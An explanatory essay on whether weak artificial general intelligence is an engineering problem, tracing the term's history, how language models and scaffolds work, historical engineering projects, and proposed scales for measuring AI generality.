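# Weak artificial general intelligence: whether it is an engineering problem, and what should count as it

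## The claim and the words it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, whereas most software handles one. Researchers have never agreed on how wide the range has to be or how well the machine has to perform across it. A "weak AGI" can take on many kinds of task but does them only moderately well by human standards. "Very weak AGI" is the lowest level of performance at which calling a system general would still be informative.

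Some researchers and company leaders hold that building such a system is an engineering problem. This view combines two claims. The first, about method, is that limited general intelligence needs no new idea, only the work of building, scaling and connecting what people already know how to make. (A conceptual problem, by contrast, is one that no known method would solve however well people carried it out.) The second, about words, is that "very weak AGI" has a definite meaning, so that two people looking at the same system could agree on whether it qualifies. The first claim depends on the second, because nobody can check whether known methods meet a standard that nobody has set. The standard could also be set so low that products already on sale meet it, which would make the first claim true but uninformative.

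Published statements rarely match the claim exactly. The closest is probably *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, in which Khoja and Hiscott (2025) assessed the models of the day on ten human cognitive abilities and concluded that "business-as-usual" research and engineering would close most of the gaps. But they thought continual learning (lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended) would need a breakthrough, and their standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is much higher than weak AGI. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six basic research problems that scaling up current models would not solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Its standard is also human-level competence, so a reader could accept every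 item on the list and still think that *weak* AGI is a matter of engineering.

### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper mostly about self-replicating molecular factories and the arms races they might set off. Late in the paper, Gubrud discusses artificial intelligence as a second technology that could produce the same instability. Gubrud used the term for systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, but they had to be able to replace people in jobs ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. This is a demanding standard, since a machine that did a little of everything badly would not replace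 anyone.

The phrase then went unnoticed for years. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but liked the alternatives less. 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, adds that "Synthetic Intelligence" was also rejected, and that around 2005 Gubrud joined an online discussion to point out the earlier use. Legg recalled that the group responded by asking, roughly, who he was.

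In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says some researchers thought that projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had drawn the field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines. They used the term "artificial general intelligence" to return to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down. Bryson says the term was used to divide researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, although much of the "narrow" work on games later contributed to general progress.

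Goertzel had doubts about the word "general". No real system will ever be totally general, Goertzel writes, though some are more general than others, and a system's generality is distinct from its intelligence. If so, the idea of a general system that is barely competent is coherent. But Gubrud's definition requires human-level power, which makes "weak AGI" close to a contradiction.

Both senses are still in use. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value, which is Gubrud's standard applied to civilian work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses the word in the other sense. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, so on this view AGI arrived years ago.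 The researcher Andy Matuschak similarly called GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", arguing that it handled almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Others reject the term altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines, only different abilities that sometimes interfere with each other. Her objection is stronger against the idea that generality is a single inner faculty than against using "general" merely to count the kinds of task a system can do.

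### Weak AI is something else

"Weak AI" is an older term, unrelated to weak AGI, that comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he uses it for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by making hypotheses about it precise enough to test. Strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind, and that the program explains how human understanding works. Searle did not object to weak AI and set out to refute strong AI.

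The argument is the Chinese room. Someone who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching symbols by their shapes alone. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it. The person follows the rules and passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. The person has done everything a computer running a program does, and still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

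Searle's argument, to which a popular reply is that the whole room understands even if the person does not, assumes that the answers are already as good as a human's. His distinction is about whether the machine has a mind, so a machine that beat every human at every task could still be only a tool, and a clumsy machine with real understanding would prove strong AI right. Weak AGI is a category of performance, so a system can qualify whether or not it has a mind.

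Many people also use "weak AI" for any system built for a single task. Goertzel disliked this usage, partly because machines like Deep Blue are hardly weak at their task, and partly because Searle had already given "strong AI" a meaning. Deep Blue is weak AI in the single-task sense, but it isn't a weak AGI, because its skill at chess doesn't extend to anything else.

### What the systems are

Today, the engineering claim is mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, cut into words and fragments of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

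Training starts with random weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of real text, looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually follows, and computes a penalty, −log *p*. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to shrink the penalty slightly, makes all the nudges, and repeats this on more text, through trillions of tokens. To generate writing, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

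Nobody puts facts or skills into this procedure by hand, but a network cannot get a low penalty on chemistry textbooks without capturing a good deal of chemistry. Agüera y Arcas, in Musser's article, treats predicting the next word as a special task, unlike chess, because a network needs very broad knowledge and skills to do this narrow task well.

A network trained only in this way continues text, so it sometimes follows a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a complete attempt at a task, a scorer assigns the attempt a number, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The scorer may be a person, a second network trained to imitate people's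 ratings, or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code passes its tests. Because this method needs only a way to grade the result, and not a text that shows the right next token at every step, a model can arrive at methods that nobody wrote down for it. Grading is much harder for a business plan than for a proof or a program.

Rewarding correct final answers to hard problems also produced "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released its first in 2024. Khoja and Hiscott call that advance a "standard breakthrough", one grade above ordinary engineering and one below a paradigm shift such as the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Someone else might call it reinforcement learning, a decades-old technique, applied to a new kind of network at great expense.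 So people can agree entirely on what happened in 2024 and still disagree on whether it took a new idea.

Once training is over, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and the only other information it has is the text it receives as input. To do useful work, it also needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to act. (Benchmark makers call it a harness.) Suppose the job is to repair a faulty program. The scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs a command to open a file, and the scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the text and calls the model again. The model then outputs a change, and the scaffold applies it, runs the tests and adds the results to the text for the next round. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the budget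 runs out. Notes saved to a file can serve as a crude memory, since the scaffold can put them back into the input a week later. A model that runs in such a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last, is an agent.

The software around a model, called a scaffold, can matter as much as the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The adapter is purely a piece of engineering, and results like this help make the engineering claim attractive. They also mean that capability should be assessed for a model together with its software.

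### Why forecasters care

A date for the arrival of AGI means nothing until AGI is defined. The forecasting site Metaculus has run separate questions for a weaker and a stricter definition. On *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median forecast was at one point February 2027. On the stricter question, about the first "general AI system", the median in about late October 2025 was June 2033. These medians were recorded at different times, so the six-year gap is rough, but quoting either date as "when forecasters expect AGI" would be misleading.

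By late 2026 senior figures disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September that it had, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was two to three years away in an interview covered in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026).

A forecast depends as much on the kind of work that remains as on where the bar is set. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found the record dismal. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and their predictions looked just like those of amateurs. About a third of the experts, and a similar share of the amateurs, had picked a date 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala explain the poor record partly by distinguishing grind from insight. People are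 fairly good at predicting grind, which takes hard work and money. Video games, for example, involve plenty of creative labour, but their release dates, though often optimistic, are seldom absurd. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians, they noted, rarely put dates on problems the size of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved in 2012. That problem was at least clearly stated, whereas if AGI needs a missing idea, nobody can say for certain what the idea is.

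Armstrong and Sotala hold that forecasts based on grind deserve more trust only if the forecaster has first shown that grind is enough. They found that forecasters often skipped this step, notably when they argued directly from faster computers to AI. The same test applies to newer forecasts. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the ten-ability measure by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott classify nearly everything on that path as grind, with continual learning as the exception, so most of the uncertainty in the dates should come from continual learning.

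## What makes a problem engineering rather than conceptual

Anyone who claims that weak AGI needs only more engineering has to be able to tell engineering problems from conceptual ones before they are solved. A problem is closer to engineering when people can specify the goal, apply a known method, roughly predict how much progress more effort will bring, and trace failures to a particular component.

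A goal is specific enough when people who otherwise disagree would accept the same test of success. For example, they could agree on how to test whether a bridge carries forty-tonne lorries, but not on how to test whether it is beautiful. People can run a method when they could begin tomorrow, know that each step is possible, and have some reason to think the last step reaches the goal. Returns are predictable when past spending shows roughly what the next million dollars will buy. Failures are traceable when engineers can find the faulty component and change it without redesigning the rest.

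A problem can have some of these marks without the others. A famous mathematical conjecture has a clear goal but often no known method of proof. The marks also come in degrees, especially how practical the known method is. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10¹²⁰ games, so nobody can run it. Other methods fall between that program and one that finishes overnight, because they would need a billion dollars, a trillion dollars, or the computers of forty years from now. A large project also contains many problems, and one conceptual problem among fifty routine ones is enough to make the finishing date unpredictable.

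### Four projects outside AI

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The planners of the atomic bomb then thought the main jobs left were to make enough uranium-235 or plutonium and to build a gun that could fire one piece of it into another fast enough to explode. They were right about uranium, but in 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that gives off stray neutrons, which would make a gun-type bomb fizzle before the pieces had fully met. The laboratory switched to implosion, which uses shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. A small group there had been studying implosion since 1943, and it worked in July 1945. It took a lot of ingenuity, so an engineering problem can still need new ideas. But building the bomb remained an engineering problem because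 the physicists could trace the failure to one isotope, and the goal, the factories and most of the physics stayed the same.

Apollo had an even clearer goal. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. NASA expected to need much bigger rockets, a way to dock in space and a lot of money, and mostly it did. One of the worst technical problems was that the fuel burning in the Saturn V rocket's main engine oscillated violently enough to destroy the engine on its test stand. The designers had no theory that showed how to prevent this, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the plate that injects the fuel until the oscillations died out on their own. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. Trial and error counts as a known method if each trial is affordable and the results keep improving,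 even when nobody fully understands why. Developers of neural networks often work in much the same way.

Powered flight shows how badly people can misjudge whether a problem is conceptual or engineering. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896 and thought he then needed to build a bigger one with a better engine. His team built it with $50,000 from the War Department, and it fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903. Launch and structural failures probably caused the crashes, but the machine also had no proper means of keeping its wings level. Wilbur and Orville Wright had decided in 1899 that control was the unsolved part. They learned to balance a glider by twisting its wings, tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel when the published figures for lift proved wrong, and had a glider they could steer by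 the end of 1902. They still needed an engine and propellers, and they flew nine days after Langley's second crash. In October 1903, the New York Times had suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The problem had by then been an engineering one for about a year, but almost nobody outside the Wrights' circle was in a position to know that.

Controlled fusion falls between an engineering problem and a conceptual one. Physicists have known since the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952 that people can make fusion release energy on Earth, but the test did not show how to do it usefully. They have an unusually precise goal, based on a condition John Lawson worked out in the 1950s. In its current form, the condition multiplies the fuel's density by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. For the easiest fuel, a self-heating reaction needs a product of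 about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would have controlled fusion energy within two decades, but physicists still had to deal with the many ways hot gas can escape a magnetic field. The best machines nevertheless improved the product roughly ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, and this progress was very predictable. But each further step needed a larger machine, and the next one cost tens of billions and ran years late. In 2022 an American laboratory used lasers to get 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of light, although the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. Someone could fairly call fusion either an engineering problem that costs too much or a conceptual problem whose missing idea is a cheap enough design.

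### AI's own record

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, used something close to the first two marks in a 1957 lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They called a problem well-structured if people could state it explicitly and quantitatively and then solve it with known, feasible computations. They said most executive decisions are ill-structured, because the goal is vague or no procedure exists. They thought that heuristic search, in which rules of thumb guide a program through many possibilities, would soon handle these problems too. Their evidence was a program that found proofs of theorems, another that learned to tell one letter from another, and a few that played checkers fairly well or chess at a basic level. They admitted that examples were "still very few", but forecast that within ten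 years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

On this view, the remaining work was to write more programs of the same kind and run them on faster machines. That was roughly true for chess. Deep Blue won in 1997 with heuristic search, at about 200 million positions a second. Simon and Newell had the right method, but they underestimated the computation it needed, and their forecast was off by thirty years. The view was wrong about ordinary work, because a rule of thumb for chess does not help with a sick-leave policy, one of their own examples of an ill-structured problem. Simon still called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology"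 in an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport, and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). The chess forecast had a date and a test, so anyone can see that it missed, but the forecasts that used terms like "important" and "considerable aesthetic value" are much harder to judge.

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give AI programs common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that programs failed outside their specialties because they lacked it, and that the solution was to enter it by hand. They stored knowledge in frames, each a record for one concept with named slots. The frame for coke, the fuel, had slots for its ingredients and its hardness. The team planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia and everything its writers had assumed readers already knew. For example, a reader of "Napoleon died on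 St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. Cyc would need facts about death, fame and gossip to do the same.

On paper this was a very good engineering plan, with measures of progress and a statement of what failure would mean. At one paragraph per person per day, the encyclopedia's roughly 30,000 articles, mostly a paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years. The plan also depended on the team's guess that the number of new common-sense frames needed per article would fall from dozens in 1985 to about 0.1 after a few thousand articles. The whole encyclopedia would need 720,000 frames at two dozen per article, but only 3,000 at 0.1.

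The plan had two weaknesses. Most of its measures counted what people put into Cyc, and only one or two tested whether other programs worked better with Cyc attached. Several of its responses to failure were also just to continue the same work. Lenat and colleagues wrote that if Cyc did not help other programs, it might simply not have reached the "knee of the curve" yet, which a believer could say however large Cyc became.

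Ten years later Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported a person-century of work and about a million hand-made axioms. The team had replaced much of the original design, moving from frames to a richer logic and giving each assertion an explicit context, so that it could trace and repair faults. Lenat now called the precise number of assertions a "red herring", reasonably, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones, but this left outsiders with even less to measure. The million axioms were meant to "prime the pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading, and Lenat thought that point was near. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported that the people selling Cyc still gathered knowledge for each customer by interviewing experts and going through documents. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total at 40 years, 30 million rules, $200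 million and 2,000 person-years, and reports no evidence of general intelligence.

In *Logic, Math and AI*, Stephen Wolfram takes Cyc's failure as a sign of a missing idea. He says its main lesson is that representing the world takes frameworks "beyond logic alone". He is probably right about Cyc, but it is less clear whether he is right about the problem itself. Lenat had argued that statistics could not determine who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and had dismissed machine learning as a "free-lunch" tactic until the axioms were in place. Language models now resolve such pronouns without axioms. A method can exist for years before anyone knows what it can do. Researchers had the basic technique for training neural networks in the 1980s, but they lacked the necessary computing power, text and network designs, and had no good reason to expect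 that these would produce common sense.

Self-driving cars are the easiest case for engineering optimists to claim, although they took far longer than the optimists expected. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. The cars could already drive long routes, so only refinement seemed to remain. In 2020, members of the public in Phoenix could ride in cars with nobody at the wheel. By then, much of the image recognition was done by neural networks of a kind that first proved effective in 2012, so the methods had changed even in this case.

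The project, now an Alphabet company called Waymo, gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and ran in 15 US cities by October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In May, SFist (2026) reported a plan for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. The service still grows area by area. In late October, Lambert (2026) described an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across five markets in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Hubbard (2026) analysed data from California's regulator in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The data show about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September. Over the third quarter, remote staff helped a car about four times per hundred rides. Collisions, counting any contact however minor, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven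 quarters.

Many unusual situations still had to be handled after 2012. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, in Roads & Bridges, reports that in 2026 some cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, which led to the fleet's sixth recall. Earlier recalls had dealt with flooded roads and stopped school buses. Waymo paused freeway driving and told FOX Business, for *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, that it was working the lessons into its software and expected to resume soon. The pause lasted more than two months, according to Hubbard. Engineers could trace each of these failures to a situation and correct it, as the engineering view predicts, but nobody could say how many such situations were left. Profitability is also an open question, since Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo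 lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

The goal also narrowed, from driving wherever a person can to driving in certain mapped areas with help on call. Commenters in *At least an equal level of data efficiency*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagree about whether achieving the narrower goal counts. One accepts that the limits made the problem easier but argues that Waymo's crash data show the approach works. Another compares the companies' safety claims to Soviet propaganda. The published safety data favour the first commenter, but the second could still argue that Waymo has not solved the problem people posed in 2009.

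### A disputed case: reasoning in 2024

The reasoning models of 2024 are harder to classify, because every ingredient was already public. In 2022 researchers at Google had shown that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps. Another group had trained a model on its own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that reached correct answers. Reinforcement learning was decades old. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple recipe. It took a model trained to predict text, gave it problems in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. On a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy rose from about 16% to 71%. Its chains of reasoning also grew longer, though DeepSeek had not asked for longer ones.

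The goal was very clear, because a program could mark the answers. A well-funded laboratory could have run the method in 2022, though it might have worked poorly on the weaker models of that year. Failures were harder to trace. Developers can read a model's steps and see where they go wrong, but they cannot open the network and replace the part responsible, so they adjust the training and try again, as the rocket designers did. The change in 2024 was that returns became predictable. Before then, nobody outside a few laboratories had good grounds for expecting a large investment to succeed. That year OpenAI published curves showing that accuracy rose steadily with more computing, both in training and while the model was answering.

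The problem was an engineering one because known methods solved it, but finding out that they would was still a real discovery. The result also confirmed only one of two claims that people made in 2023 under the same name, which was that some combination of published techniques would be enough for hard mathematics. It didn't support the other claim, that larger text predictors would be enough, because it took a different kind of training.

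### Fixing the terms in advance

People who disagree about whether a problem is engineering or conceptual can usually both fit the outcome to their view. An optimist can call a success engineering because it used older parts, and can attribute a failure to lack of money, while a sceptic can attribute the same failure to a missing idea. In 2023 hobbyists ran language models in loops that generated their own goals and stored notes, with mostly poor results. Some people concluded that the models lacked something basic, and others that the loops needed work. Similar loops around later models complete long programming jobs, and both camps can still fit that result to their views.

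History does not settle the matter either. A contribution to Marcus's *AGI will not happen in your lifetime* lists Simon and Newell's logic and later knowledge engineering among the methods that once made AGI seem close, and concludes that it is "never just a matter of software". These disappointments are a good reason to distrust confident claims. But Deep Blue shows that "never" is too strong, and the list leaves out problems that people solved and then stopped thinking of as AI.

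The claim about weak AGI becomes testable if the people making it fix four things beforehand:

1. **The target.** This is a written test with a pass mark. It states which tools the system may use and how much human help it may have, since four remote interventions per hundred rides could be a pass or a fail.
2. **The inventory.** This is every method that someone had described by the date of the claim, in enough detail for a competent team to start building. In December 2026 it includes training on text, reinforcement learning against a scorer, and scaffolds. Enlarging, tuning and combining these methods counts as engineering.
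3. **The budget.** This is a sum of money and a deadline, without which exhaustive chess would qualify.
4. **The rule for new ideas.** A component is a new idea if it is missing from the inventory and if the system fails the test when its builders remove that component and spend the same money on the rest.

People are most likely to cheat when choosing what goes into the inventory. An entry as broad as "neural networks" would mean that almost nothing counted as new, and one as narrow as "the models on sale today" would mean that almost everything did. Lists of AI's landmark ideas, such as the blogger Scott Alexander's, also depend on how broadly each idea is described. Requiring each entry to have enough detail for someone to start building rules out both extremes. Under this rule, the training method of 2024 is engineering, and a way for models to keep learning after training would be too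 if it combined published procedures.

The engineering claim is true if a system passes within the budget using only the inventory, and false if passing requires a new idea. If the money runs out first, the claim has failed as stated, but that does not prove that an idea is missing, because the cost estimate may have been wrong, as it was for chess. To show that an idea is missing, a sceptic needs evidence that returns flattened while spending rose, or that systems built in different ways by different teams still fail in the same way. Until one of these things happens, we can say only that a method exists and that nobody yet knows whether it is enough.

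## Generality measured by breadth and depth

Anyone who sets a threshold for general intelligence has to decide how many kinds of task a system must handle (breadth) and how well it must handle them (depth). People who conflate the two tend to argue past each other, one pointing to everything a chatbot can attempt and the other to everything it gets wrong. The best-known attempt to separate them comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common scale in the form of a grid, with rows for depth and columns for breadth.

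| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small jobs online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
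| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill. To be rated Competent at writing English, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, which is much harder than matching the median person. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can be far better at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but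 only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI".

The grid can settle some disputes about words. Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived years ago fits the Emerging level, while OpenAI's charter describes something closer to Exceptional. People who hold these two views can still put the same chatbot in the same cell.

Emerging is the level that matters most for weak AGI, and it has the loosest threshold. The levels above it compare a system with skilled people, but Emerging compares it with an unskilled human, which makes the standard easy to meet for specialist knowledge and hard for everyday abilities. Someone who has never studied Finnish cannot translate it, so even a phrasebook would do better. But almost anyone can follow the plot of a film or remember what a friend said yesterday, and a machine needs considerable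 ability to do the same. The chatbots of 2023 also met the column's requirement to learn new skills rather poorly, since their weights were fixed and they could at most pick up a pattern from examples in their input.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, whether any are compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since no person can do everything either. Suppose the list has 100 tasks and a system must pass 90. A system that is Competent at 90 tasks and cannot do the other ten counts as a Competent AGI, while one that is Competent at 89 and narrowly misses on the other eleven counts only as an Emerging AGI, even though most employers would find the second more useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the grid with making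 generality an explicit axis. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests.

The levels have become a shared vocabulary even without a task list. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses its own scale, which labels general-purpose AI at average human level "weak" AGI. That bar is lower than Competent, because the average person cannot program or read Finnish and so performs far worse at these tasks than the typical person who can.

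### Generality in degrees

The grid has six levels of depth but only two of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality is not a yes-or-no property, and that anyone trying to forecast a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Morris and colleagues could accept this, since they define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wider or narrower. But their table has nowhere to record the difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades, above a zero for systems that can do nothing in any domain:

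- G.1: one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks.
- G.2: a family of related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every domain.

They put AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's cars at G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could also operate a computer, both get G.3.

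These grades distinguish a chatbot from a chess program better than they distinguish two chatbots. G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to just under half of them, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the progress between the two language models on other scales, for autonomy and goal complexity. The grades also measure depth as well as breadth. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, so a program that played fifty board games badly would have no obvious grade. This matters for weak AGI, which would do many things without mastering them. An assessor also has to count domains to award G.4, and law could be counted as one domain or twenty.

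### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that at least equals a well-educated adult in both breadth and depth. Its measure, which Khoja and Hiscott used in their forecasts, covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century in which psychologists gave people many different mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well.

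| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt | 0 | 7 |
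| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
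| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability divides into narrower ones, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, inferring beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for adapting.

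Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions and sample questions instead of a fixed test. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, and can reword the questions in case the developer trained the model on them. This keeps the measure from going out of date but leaves room for the grader's judgement. GPT-5's total was 58% in an earlier version of the paper and is 57% in the latest. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores don't show the past year's progress.

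A list of abilities that works for testing people may not work for machines. A child who can do long division in her head is probably good at other things too, but the same inference fails for a calculator. Morris and colleagues warn that evaluators should check whether psychological tests suit computers before relying on them. A score of 100% also requires mastery of every item, and plenty of university graduates would fall short of that. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 52% if memory storage counted double and 63% if the list left it out.

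### Adding up an uneven profile

A total also doesn't show how the points are spread. A system that scores five out of ten in each of the ten domains totals 50, and so does one that scores ten in five domains and zero in the other five. If the score is instead the minimum, the result in the worst domain, the first system gets five and the second gets zero. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, also gives five and zero here, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

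Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they advise reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a different total, based on a family of averages controlled by a number *p*. Each average is found by raising every score to the power *p*, taking the ordinary average, and raising the result to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the minimum, so with a lower *p*, strengths make up less for weaknesses. Fourati then averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. The table applies these rules to the two imaginary systems and to the earlier scores for GPT-5, with each domain as a percentage.

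| Rule | Even system | Lopsided system | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (*p* = 1) | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| *p* = ½ | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's average over *p* | 50 | about 12 | 24 |

GPT-4's score drops from 27 to 7 on Fourati's measure. Fourati argues for the stricter rule because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and a complex machine can do no more than its weakest essential part allows.

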